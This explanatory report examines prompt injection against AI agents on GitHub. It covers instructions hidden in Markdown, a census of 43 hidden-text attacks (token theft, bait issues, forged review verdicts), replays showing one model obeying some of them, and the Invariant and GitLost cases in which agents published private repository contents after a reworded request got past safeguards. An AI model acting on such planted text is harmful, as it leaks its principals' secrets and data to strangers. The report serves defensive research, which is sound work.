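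Willison raised a related objection to Meta's rule, whose original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted inputs and the ability to change state can do damage without any private data, though he also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore only change things that don't matter to its user's security, as in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

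Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent but harder to apply. An operator can usually list the private files an agent can open, but deciding whether a system is sensitive requires a judgement about what might go wrong, which a simple rule was supposed to avoid. The documentation bot, for example, could only propose changes, and the people at risk were the site's visitors, so an operator might reasonably have concluded that it lacked property B. Microsoft nevertheless recommends the Rule of Two for AI workflows, alongside tokens with minimal permissions. As a minimum standard, the rule would still exclude many dangerous designs.

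### Agents that need all three

Some people object that the most useful agents need all three capabilities. Meta partly agrees, saying that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that answers strangers' issues overnight is an example.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026 and limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode loses some functions and isn't meant for everyone.

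Removing the ability to send data out is harder for an agent whose job is to reply in public, so access to private data is often the easiest capability to give up. A support agent can answer most questions from the user guide and the list of known bugs, which a project could publish anyway. Operators who say their agent needs private data may mean that it needs a few particular files. Restricting the agent to those files doesn't remove the capability, but it limits what a stranger can steal.

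Better models might also make the combination less dangerous. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, 72 is a fairer sample size, and the limit rises to about 4%.

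An Anthropic employee suggested the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison says he would love to believe that claim, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of running a project's tests.

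## How do instructions hidden in markup reach the agent, and who plants them?

The stranger in the support-agent example wrote the request in plain view, at the end of a bug report. Attackers can also hide a request from a maintainer reading the issue, because GitHub shows people a processed version of the issue, while most agents receive the text as its author typed it.

### Raw text and the rendered page

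People write issues in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which, for example, two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold. GitHub converts, or renders, this raw text into the page that visitors see. Here is the raw text of a harmless issue:

```
**Export fails** when a note's title has an accented letter.

1. Create a note called "Café".
2. Choose *Export*.

<!-- Reminder to myself: add a screenshot tomorrow. -->
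```

The rendered page looks like this:

> **Export fails** when a note's title has an accented letter.
>
> 1. Create a note called "Café".
> 2. Choose *Export*.

The reminder doesn't appear on the page because the reporter put it in an HTML comment, the text between `<!--` and `-->`. GitHub accepts some HTML, the language of web pages, inside Markdown. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* describes this way of hiding content from the rendered page.

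An agent usually reads an issue's raw Markdown. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, the API returns this form unless a program requests another, such as the rendered HTML. The support agent's `read_issue` tool would therefore return the reminder along with the bug report. A model can probably recognize the passage as a comment, but comments are common in issues, so the presence of one doesn't indicate an attack.

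A maintainer can see an issue's raw text by opening it for editing, but few people would do this for a report that already looks complete.

### Four ways to hide text

HTML comments are the simplest way to hide instructions in markup. Projects routinely use them for harmless purposes. For instance, a comment in the template that GitHub copies into each new issue might ask the reporter to include a version number.

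A second method uses Unicode characters that have no visible shape. One group, called tags, mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so someone can write whole sentences that most software doesn't display. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* describes a demonstration by Riley Goodside in which invisible instructions in pasted text caused ChatGPT to create an image. The post it quotes suggests that models can read these characters because their training data contained some.

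GitHub displays a warning when a file contains bidirectional Unicode text, which can change the order in which characters appear on screen. In May 2025, it added a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's announcements of these warnings don't mention issues.

GitHub renders LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, in both issues and files. *Coloring Text in GitHub Markdown* (pauljnav, 2026) explains that people can use LaTeX to color text in issues. White text disappears against a white page, but a maintainer who uses GitHub's dark theme would see it.

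The last method uses CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, to hide a passage or shrink its text to zero size. It fails on github.com because GitHub removes inline styles before displaying a page, so the text stays visible. Package registries, documentation sites and the previews in some code editors leave the styling in place, which makes the method more useful in a README than in an issue.

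Nakibly and Babo measured how often each technique occurs in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub. (A star is a user's bookmark, and the number of stars is a rough measure of popularity.)

| Technique | What a reader sees on github.com | READMEs containing it | READMEs where it carries text aimed at AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Nothing | 88,983 | 105 |
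| Invisible Unicode | Nothing, or characters in a different order | 1,777 | 1 |
| White LaTeX | Text that blends into a white page | 29 | 0 |
| CSS hiding | The text, because GitHub removes the styling | 14,275 | 1 |

Invisible Unicode is prominent in published demonstrations, but people rarely seem to use it to hide instructions for agents. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 invisible passages by hand. Nearly all were legitimate, such as characters that select an emoji variant or that Persian spelling requires. Only one contained a message for AI agents, which told them to praise every change by a particular contributor.

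### What hiding adds

Hiding an instruction in an issue keeps human readers from noticing it. This gives the attacker no more control over the model, which can also follow visible instructions, so it helps only if a person looks at the issue before the agent acts.

Hiding instructions in markup helps an attacker most when a person decides whether to hand an issue to an agent, because that person judges the issue by the rendered page. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) describes a flaw that Orca Security found in Codespaces, GitHub's service for running development environments on remote machines. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, automatically processed instructions hidden in an issue, which gave the attacker control of the agent in the developer's environment. A developer who had read the issue first would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has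 since patched the flaw.

An event-driven agent usually runs before anyone has read the issue, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the instructions from people for the agent to receive them. Hiding them still helps afterwards, because a maintainer who skims the page sees an ordinary report and has no reason to delete it or check what the agent did.

Hidden text is easier to defend against than visible instructions. A program can find an HTML comment without understanding it, and can usually delete it without losing anything the reporter wanted a maintainer to read. A visible instruction reads like the rest of the report, so no simple rule can remove it.

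Attackers sometimes try to mislead filters as well as people. The research organization MITRE covers both aims in *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some of the attacks Nakibly and Babo found combined the two by disguising the wording of hidden text.

### Counting the hidden instructions

Microsoft's researchers had seen an injection hidden in an HTML comment in a public repository, but a few sightings can't show how common the practice is. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware published a census of hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub, covering 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments.

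About 95.1 million of these items came from their own crawl, which collected every public issue and pull request opened between 1 June and 30 September 2026. The remaining 47.6 million came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extends the census back to August 2025 and supplies the comments that the crawl left out. However, in August 2026 the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl recorded, so the census probably misses most hidden text in comments.

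Nakibly and Babo first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A list of 3,721 phrases produced 123 candidates from one month of posts, but 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English that happened to match, and many came from people discussing prompt injection or reporting vulnerabilities. They therefore searched for hidden text instead, regardless of its wording.

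| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collect issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with HTML comments, apart from routine markers left by bots | 4,902,477 |
| Screen with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, told to flag an item when unsure | 34,448 |
| Re-examine with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra | 13,141 |
| Remove items whose hidden text came entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
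| Review every remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the two models had kept. If a project's template contains a hidden line telling AI agents to identify themselves, GitHub copies that line into every new pull request, so a naive count would attribute hundreds of hidden instructions to the contributors. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of the relevant templates since August 2025. Two passages matched if they were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing, if one contained the other and the shorter was at least half as long as the longer, or if shared words made up at least 85% of the distinct words in the two.

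The manual review removed another 2,970 items. Of these, 1,901 were false positives or came from owners testing their own agents, 11 were openly declared security tests, and 30 targeted workflows with no AI. Another 526 were markers that only conventional software reads, and Nakibly and Babo could not find anything that reads the other 502.

The stronger model had labeled 1,019 of the items that reached the reviewers as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The reviewers found 11 more attacks among items that the model had placed in a milder category. The census doesn't include any attack that the models wrongly dismissed at either stage, because the reviewers never saw it.

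A second reviewer independently labeled 243 items, including all 43 attacks, and the two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the categories are.

The 2,281 findings come from 435 repositories and amount to about 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo sort them by purpose.

| Purpose | Findings | Example |
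|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent's note claiming an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request for Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A line telling agents not to edit the part of a pull request meant for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | A false instruction telling a labeling agent to contact an outside server |

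In the crawl, findings per million new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 in June to 15.4 in September. Most of the increase came from projects coordinating their own agents. The crawl found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in the four months from June to September, too few to show a trend.

### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. This excludes an owner who plants an injection in their own project to test their own agent, but includes a stranger who plants the same text there.

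By this definition, attacks are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four were in pull requests. The attackers had three kinds of goals.

Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, such as the credentials on the runner. One was in an issue filed in July 2026 on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Maintainers saw a bug report about keys that contain special characters. In a hidden comment, the attacker invented a maintenance mode, told the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues that the mode was active, and named the agent's real command-line tool. The comment included instructions to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might publish it. The attacker was trying to cross the trust boundary between the text of an issue, which anyone can write, and the tool that could read the token.

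Sixteen attacks tried to use the agent for a side job. One account made eleven of them by filing the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent working on it to first star the account's other repositories and follow the account. The victims would be whoever sent an agent to fix the issue. Another attack targeted a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features that users request. One request asked for a new command, included a hidden condition that would award the requester a million points, and asked the agent to keep this secret during review.

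Eight attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict. In a Microsoft project, a hidden note claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue and told the triage agent to report that the issue had passed. If the workflow relies on this report to decide which issues go further, the agent that is supposed to stop bad input lets it in, even if the agent holds no private data.

One account filed eleven near-identical issues, which makes the overall shares a little misleading. Without those issues, 19 of 32 attacks (59%) were attempts to steal secrets, compared with 44% of all 43.

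The attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project runs. Of these, 17 were aimed at triage agents, five at continuous-integration agents and two at review agents. The other 19 were meant for any agent that read the item. Of all 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four against Gemini CLI. The average rate across GitHub is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a well-known project that advertises its AI triage.

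Nine attacks named the victim agent's own tools or output fields. These names appear in a project's workflow files, so the attacker must have read the files before writing the issue.

Security researchers probably planted some of the attacks. Six of the attacks would send data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several of the targeted projects pay rewards for reported vulnerabilities. The accounts were also well established. For the 35 attacks whose posting account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. Nakibly and Babo count the suspected researchers' posts as attacks anyway, because the services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher from a thief. This rule is reasonable for measuring exposure, but it means the census of 43 attacks can't show how many of the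 people behind them intended harm.

Hidden text tends to stay online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still there with their text intact. The account behind the bait issues had removed seven of the others, and only one attacked project had deleted an attack. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but closed issues keep their text, so an agent searching old issues for duplicates can still read it.

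The two million READMEs contained far fewer attacks, only four, which were copies of two texts. One told any language model reading it to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told coding agents to run a long installation and training process without asking their users to confirm. Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026, in case attackers prefer new and obscure ones, and found no attacks in their READMEs.

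### Why most hidden instructions come from the projects themselves

In the largest group of findings, which covered 178 repositories, projects used HTML comments to send messages to their own agents. Nakibly and Babo had no category for this when they started. Owners, members, collaborators and project leads wrote 94% of these messages, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%.

HTML comments in an issue's discussion thread are a convenient way for agents to leave messages. Every agent on the project can already read and write to the thread. The comments keep the messages out of people's way, and the project needs no database or extra service to store them.

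In one project, several agents look for work at the same time. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim with an identifier and a time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If another agent posted a claim earlier, it leaves the issue alone. Messages like these between agents make up 71% of the group. Another 23% are instructions to the project's AI from a maintainer or a template, and 5% are instructions from a workflow.

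Five repositories account for 56% of these findings, and the median repository in the group has a single star, so the findings don't show that most GitHub projects work this way. But the practice is spreading quickly. In the crawl, 11 projects used such markers in June and 69 did in September.

These markers create a security problem because they are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type the same characters. If the program or model reading a marker doesn't check who posted it, a stranger can pass for one of the project's own agents. For example, a stranger could post a false claim on an issue so that the agents leave it alone.

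The most dangerous markers are the ones that grant permission. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. An attacker who plants one doesn't have to persuade the model to do something unusual, because the agent is supposed to act on such markers.

A better model wouldn't necessarily help. In 533 of the 1,519 findings, a script reads the marker, and a script that checks only for the right characters will always accept a forged one. In the other 986, a model reads the marker, but even a careful model can't tell a perfect copy from a real marker by its text. The useful difference is the account that posted the marker, which GitHub records and a harness can check.

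The danger is partly hypothetical. Nakibly and Babo did not examine the code that reads these markers, so some of it may already check the author. They also found no attack that copied a marker a project actually uses. The forged review note in Microsoft's project came closest, but the attacker had invented its format. They recommend that projects accept markers only from their own bots and trusted accounts. They prefer to grant permission through a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

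### Replaying the attacks against five models

The census covers only what people posted. To estimate whether these attacks worked, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline against five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra from OpenAI.

Each model received the item's title and raw text, along with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, such as a triage agent. It could call four simulated tools, for running a command, reading a file, adding labels and posting a comment. The researchers recorded the calls that the model requested in a single response and ran none of them.

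They tested every item twice, once as raw text and once with the HTML comments removed as a control, for 430 runs in total. A response counted as compliant only if the model did what the hidden text asked and didn't do the same thing in the control run. For example, if a model listed a folder's contents in both runs, the hidden text hadn't caused that action. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the responses. The researchers checked by hand every response it labeled compliant and searched the rest for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels.

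| Model | Obeyed the hidden text | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |

Only Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed any of the attacks. It complied with 8 of the 43 (19%), seven fully and one partly. In four cases it requested commands or posts that served an attempted theft, such as printing the runner's settings, and in the other four it applied the labels the attacker wanted. Forged verdicts worked best, succeeding in four of eight attempts, compared with four of 19 for theft. This may be because a request for a particular label is much closer to a triage agent's normal work than a request to print credentials.

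Seven of Luna's eight failures came from attacks on triage agents. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

Opus and Sonnet often blocked attacks by not answering. Opus returned nothing in 22 of its 43 runs, so in a real project about half of these issues would have gone unlabeled. Six of the Opus runs and four of the Sonnet runs also ended without an answer when the hidden text was absent, so something in the visible text seems to have triggered those refusals. An attacker who can't steal anything from such an agent can still stop it from handling a particular issue.

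Luna followed only 8 of 43 attacks, a sample small enough that the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate runs from about 10% to 33%, assuming the attacks are independent. They aren't quite independent, because eleven of them are the same bait issue. Luna obeyed none of those and 8 of the other 32, or 25%. For the four models that never complied, the same assumption gives an upper limit of about 7% on the compliance rate, which is still too high for an agent that attackers can target repeatedly.

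The replay could also overstate or understate how well agents resist these attacks. Each model gave only one response, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step. They wrote their own system prompts, and a project's real prompt and harness might resist better or worse. Deployed agents may also run older models. Tests on live agents, which a later section covers, come closer to real conditions.

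### What removing hidden text does, and what it breaks

When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments, no model complied with any attack. They take this as confirmation that such a filter works against the attacks they observed. The study's design made this result almost certain. In issues, pull requests and comments, they searched only for text in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed every attack they replayed. The result shows that a filter can eliminate this method, but not that it would protect an agent from instructions written elsewhere.

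Nakibly and Babo argue that they missed little by searching only for comments, since 105 of the 107 READMEs with text for AI agents used them. This is limited evidence about attacks through issues, because maintainers write READMEs and most of their hidden text had a harmless purpose, so they had no need for a less obvious technique. Strangers attacking an agent that reads issues might hide their text another way, especially if the project is known to strip comments.

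Some products already remove hidden text. According to GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent, which works on issues that people assign to it, doesn't receive HTML comments hidden in issues or pull request comments. GitHub's MCP server also filters out invisible Unicode characters, hidden HTML attributes and invisible Markdown (GitHub, 2025).

Filtering removes the harmless hidden messages along with the attacks, and the census had 52 harmless findings for each attack. Agents that coordinate through hidden claims would no longer see each other's claims. A team that uses a hidden line to set the language of its AI reviews would lose that setting, and an agent would miss a project's hidden request to leave part of a pull request to a person.

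Filters can also damage the visible report. In *fix(sanitize): preserve angle brackets inside code blocks and inline code*, a proposed fix to GitHub's MCP server, blackwell-systems explains that the filter mistakes some program code for HTML. Many programming languages put a type in angle brackets, as in `mut_raw_ptr<int>`. The filter treats `<int>` as an HTML tag and deletes it, so the agent reads `mut_raw_ptr`. An agent diagnosing a bug then sees code that the reporter never wrote, and a maintainer looking at the page cannot tell. Removing every invisible Unicode character would also damage some emoji and Persian text.

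Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author instead of by format. The harness would strip hidden text that outsiders wrote and keep what the project's members and bots wrote. Templates complicate this because GitHub copies the project's hidden lines into outsiders' posts. The harness would have to recognize the template's text, as the census did, or it would strip those lines too.

The lockdown mode described earlier also filters by author. GitHub applies it to both visible and hidden text, so it doesn't suit triage agents.

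Removing hidden text can't catch an instruction in an issue's title or in the visible part of its body. The census also excludes these, along with instructions in code and in agents' configuration files, so its 43 attacks are a lower bound on the number people posted. A filter also cleans only the text that passes through it. If the harness filters the issue it puts in the prompt, an agent with a command line that can request the same issue from GitHub can still get the raw version.

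Attackers may not need to hide their instructions, so visible ones are a serious gap. In the GitLost case (see the next section), researchers got an agent to publish private data by using instructions that anyone looking at the issue could read.

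## How have agents been made to publish private repositories?

In two published demonstrations, an agent copied material from a private GitHub repository to a public page because a stranger requested it in an issue. In the first, from May 2025, a developer was using an assistant on their own computer. In the second, called GitLost and published in July 2026, a workflow ran without anyone watching. Both times, the request was in plain view in the issue.

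### The GitHub MCP server, May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, published an attack on agents that use GitHub's MCP server, which had about 14,000 stars at the time.

They set up a demonstration account with a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and information about the account's owner. They then connected the account to Claude Desktop, running the then-new Claude 4 Opus. As heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, the agent worked through the owner's account, so it could read everything the owner could.

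The researchers filed an issue on the Pacman repository that presented the leak as a favour to the project's author. It asked for more about the author in the README and a list of the author's other projects.

The owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue and fetched material from the private repositories. It then opened a pull request on the Pacman repository with the new README text, which was public before anyone accepted the change. The text included the name of a private repository (Jupiter Star), the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

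Willison identifies the request for the author's other projects as the key to the attack. The stranger didn't need to know the name of any private repository, because the agent could look up the owner's projects itself. The task required access to only one public repository, but the credential covered all of the owner's repositories.

The server returned the issues and files the agent requested and created the pull request the agent described. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says that everything was "working as designed". Invariant Labs also found no flaw in the server's code, and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with changes to the server alone.

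heise puts part of the blame on the owner's carelessness and part on MCP, which at the time gave developers little guidance on authentication. Better authentication would not have stopped this attack, though. The agent's credential was genuine, and its rightful owner had started the session. The failure came later, when a stranger's text determined which of the owner's repositories the agent read.

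Invariant Labs published the record of one successful run but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. The company also says that many off-the-shelf detectors, which compete with a product it sells, miss the attack, but it doesn't name them or give figures.

### Toxic agent flows

Invariant Labs calls this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, meaning an indirect prompt injection that triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. The sequence can leak data, as it did here, or execute malicious code. The company says its automated scanner found the GitHub flow, one of the first it detected.

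A toxic agent flow differs from tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's own description. An operator can guard against tool poisoning by inspecting each tool before installing it. That inspection would have found no problem with GitHub's server, because its tools contained no malicious instructions and the hostile text arrived later, in an issue.

The lethal trifecta is a combination of agent capabilities, and a toxic flow is a particular sequence of calls that uses them. An operator can check for the trifecta from a list of the agent's tools and permissions, but finding a toxic flow also requires working out which calls can follow one another and with what data.

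### GitLost, July 2026

GitHub released Agentic Workflows as a preview in February 2026. A maintainer describes a job in plain language in a Markdown file, and GitHub's software converts the file into a workflow that an AI agent carries out. On 6 July, Sasi Levi, research lead at Noma Security, published *GitLost*, which describes an attack on one such workflow. The workflow started whenever a person or an automation assigned an issue to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and reply with a comment.

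The issue that Noma's researchers filed looked like a colleague's note after a meeting, signed by a vice-president of sales. It listed three unanswered questions, about the colours of a login page, the contents of the public repository's README, and the contents of the README in a private repository called `testlocal`. The agent fetched both READMEs and answered all three questions in a public comment.

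The private README contained only the repository's name and the words "Developer test local", according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which quotes the reply and the workflow's configuration from Noma's public test repository. The leaked text wasn't sensitive, but the agent would have had the same access to a sensitive README. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the run also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

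The configuration names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the run to GitHub Copilot, but the configuration is better evidence because the workflow ran from it. Levi tried several versions of the request before a small change in wording got past the safeguards.

Press reports describe the attacker as unauthenticated, which means that they need a GitHub account but no access to the target organization. The demonstration also had two advantages that a stranger might lack:

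- The researchers knew the name of the private repository because it was theirs. A stranger would have to find or guess the name, or get the agent to reveal it as in the Invariant case.
- Someone had to assign the issue. Levi says that a GitHub automation did so, while MCP Directory says that the researchers did it themselves. A stranger would need a project that assigns new issues automatically, or a maintainer who assigns this one after reading it.

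Levi reports that the attack works the same way with other triggers. A workflow that starts as soon as someone files an issue would remove the second obstacle.

### The protections that were running

GitHub had anticipated this kind of attack. *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, explains that the company designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent would try to read data it shouldn't and misuse legitimate channels. It mentions a hijacked agent putting secrets into public issues and comments. Several protections were active in Noma's test, but the leak didn't require the agent to break any of their limits.

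| Protection | What it does | Why the README still got out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate container for the agent | Keeps the GitHub token where the agent can't see it | Another program used the token on the agent's behalf, and the agent needed only the file |
| Network firewall | Limits which sites the agent can contact | The leak went through a GitHub comment |
| Read-only GitHub tools | Stop the agent from changing a repository directly | Reading `testlocal` was enough |
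| Restricted outputs | Let the agent propose only the listed actions, which a later job carries out | The list allowed a comment |
| Threat detection | Scans proposed output for suspicious content before publication | The scan let the comment through |

GitHub's design also removes secrets such as credentials from the agent's output, but this check doesn't catch an ordinary README, which doesn't look like a credential.

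The accounts differ on which safeguard Levi's change in wording defeated. MCP Directory says the change got past the threat-detection scan, while Levi says it led the model to recast its answer when it should have refused. If both safeguards were running, both must have failed, because the model wrote the private text and the workflow published it.

None of the protections in the table compares where text came from with where it is going. The configuration had a setting to limit which repositories the GitHub tools would read. The workflow set that limit at run time, so the published file doesn't show it, but it evidently allowed `testlocal`. For output, the configuration accepted any content as long as the action was an approved comment. In *Under the hood*, GitHub said that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private "in the coming months".

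The workflow's declared permissions gave the agent read access to the files, issues and pull requests of its own repository. The job's own token cannot reach other repositories, so the agent's access to `testlocal` must have come from a separate token with a wider scope. Noma's researchers had supplied that token themselves, and much of the dispute about GitLost concerns this choice.

### How the two cases compare

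| | GitHub MCP server | GitLost |
|---|---|---|
| What started the agent | The owner's request to look at open issues | The assignment of an issue |
| Model | Claude 4 Opus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What the task needed | Issues in one public repository | An answer to one issue in a public repository |
| What the credential covered | All the owner's repositories | At least one private repository outside the workflow's own |
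| Where the data appeared | A pull request | A comment |
| What leaked | A private repository's name and personal details | A two-line README |
| Who could have stopped it | The owner, if approving each call | Nobody between the assignment and the comment |

The agents in both cases could read far more than their tasks needed, but they published the data in different ways. The Invariant agent needed write access to the public repository to open its pull request, so a read-only credential would have prevented it. In GitLost, the GitHub tools were already read-only, but a separate part of the workflow posted the comment.

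SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* reports that Levi attributes GitLost to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions are held and where its inputs come from. The organization grants the permissions for its own purposes, but any stranger can supply the input. The same description fits the Invariant case, except that the permissions belonged to one person.

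### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* also treats it as a defect in the product. Several developers objected, some in comments on the issue Noma used for the test. One pointed out that the researchers had created an access token by hand, extended it to private repositories and given it to an AI agent. Another quoted GitHub's documentation, which tells users to limit access to "the minimum set of repositories needed". On this view, the researchers had ignored GitHub's warning.

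A Hacker News commenter compared the test to running an ordinary automated job with access to secrets on code that strangers submit, which developers usually regard as the operator's mistake. SC Media also describes misconfigured workflows as a familiar cause of leaks. It cites a flaw found in April 2026 in one of Microsoft's public repositories that let a crafted issue expose the workflow's token through ordinary code injection.

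MCP Directory accepts that the researchers chose the broad token, but doesn't dismiss the demonstration for that reason, since any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. The importance of the result depends on how many organizations have connected a similarly broad credential to an agent that reads public issues. MCP Directory suspects that quite a few have, since one credential for the whole organization is more convenient than one per repository. It has no count, though, and without one nobody can say whether GitLost describes a common set-up or a rare mistake.

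The leaks can also be blamed on the model, since refusing the requests would have prevented both. Invariant Labs argues that even a well-trained model can't know the security rules of every place where people use it. In GitLost, for example, answering the README request might have been proper if a real vice-president had made it in a private repository. The answer was a leak because the issue came from an outsider and the reply would be public. GitHub records which account filed an issue and whether a repository is public, so software can check both facts without judging the wording. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* makes the related point that agent systems rely partly on the model's behaviour to enforce boundaries that code traditionally enforced.

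The case for blaming the customer is stronger for the MCP server than for GitLost. In the Invariant case, Anthropic made the desktop app, GitHub made the server and the owner chose the access, so none of them controlled the whole path from the issue to the pull request. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub supplies the harness, the GitHub tools and the step that posts the comment, and in Noma's test the customer supplied the wide token. GitHub could therefore have blocked text from a private repository before it reached a public comment, even if the customer had granted too much access. The token can fairly be called misconfigured, but GitHub was responsible for the missing check.

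Some organizations want an agent to consult private repositories when it answers public questions, for instance to find out whether an internal team has already fixed a bug. With such a check, GitHub would have to block these answers too, or ask a person to approve them.

Another Hacker News commenter proposed a simpler rule: never give an agent permissions that its user lacks. An agent answering a stranger's issue would then see only what the stranger could see, which would have prevented GitLost. The rule fits the Invariant case less well, because the agent's user there was the owner, who was allowed to read the private repositories. To cover both cases, the harness would have to restrict the agent to what the least trusted author of its input could see, as soon as the agent read a stranger's text.

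Whether GitLost is a product vulnerability or a misconfiguration affects who has to act. Software makers usually fix a vulnerability once for all their customers, often after it receives a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws. When MCP Directory published its account, it had found no CVE number and no change to GitHub's code. If GitLost is a misconfiguration, each customer has to find and correct its own tokens that grant too much access.

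GitHub has said little in public. Noma told the company about the attack before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning customers about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* later stated that GitHub had updated its documentation and that Noma considered the design flaw still present. The article is weak evidence of a fix because it doesn't say what GitHub changed, and Kiteworks sells access controls for AI agents.

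### Whether anyone has done this to a real victim

Both leaks were staged. Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories, and Expert Insights confirms that Noma used its own. Two months after GitLost was disclosed, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there were no confirmed reports of anyone exploiting it.

A lack of reports is only weak evidence that these attacks haven't happened. A successful attack would leave a public comment or pull request, but someone would have to notice it, recognize the text as private and report it. A maintainer who deleted the comment might never report the attack. The census of hidden text would have missed attacks like the two demonstrations, because their requests were visible.

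Attackers do use indirect prompt injection elsewhere. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten examples it had found on web pages, according to *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*. The attempted thefts in the hidden-text census were also real, but those attackers wanted secrets such as the runner's credentials, which can be worth more than a single private file because whoever holds them can use them to take the other files later.

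## How can a file-reading tool expose the credentials of the machine it runs on?

An agent that answers issues on a public project may have no private files to leak, but the runner it works on holds credentials. A stranger's issue may lead the agent to those credentials if it can influence which files the agent opens. Linux, the usual operating system for such runners, presents information about running programs as files, and one of those files can contain every secret the workflow gave a program.

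### What a runner holds

A runner has each credential for an ordinary reason.

| Credential | Why the runner has it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The harness sends it with each request to the company that hosts the model | Use the model at the project's expense |
| Platform token, such as GITHUB_TOKEN | The agent fetches issues and posts comments with it | Do anything the token permits until it expires |
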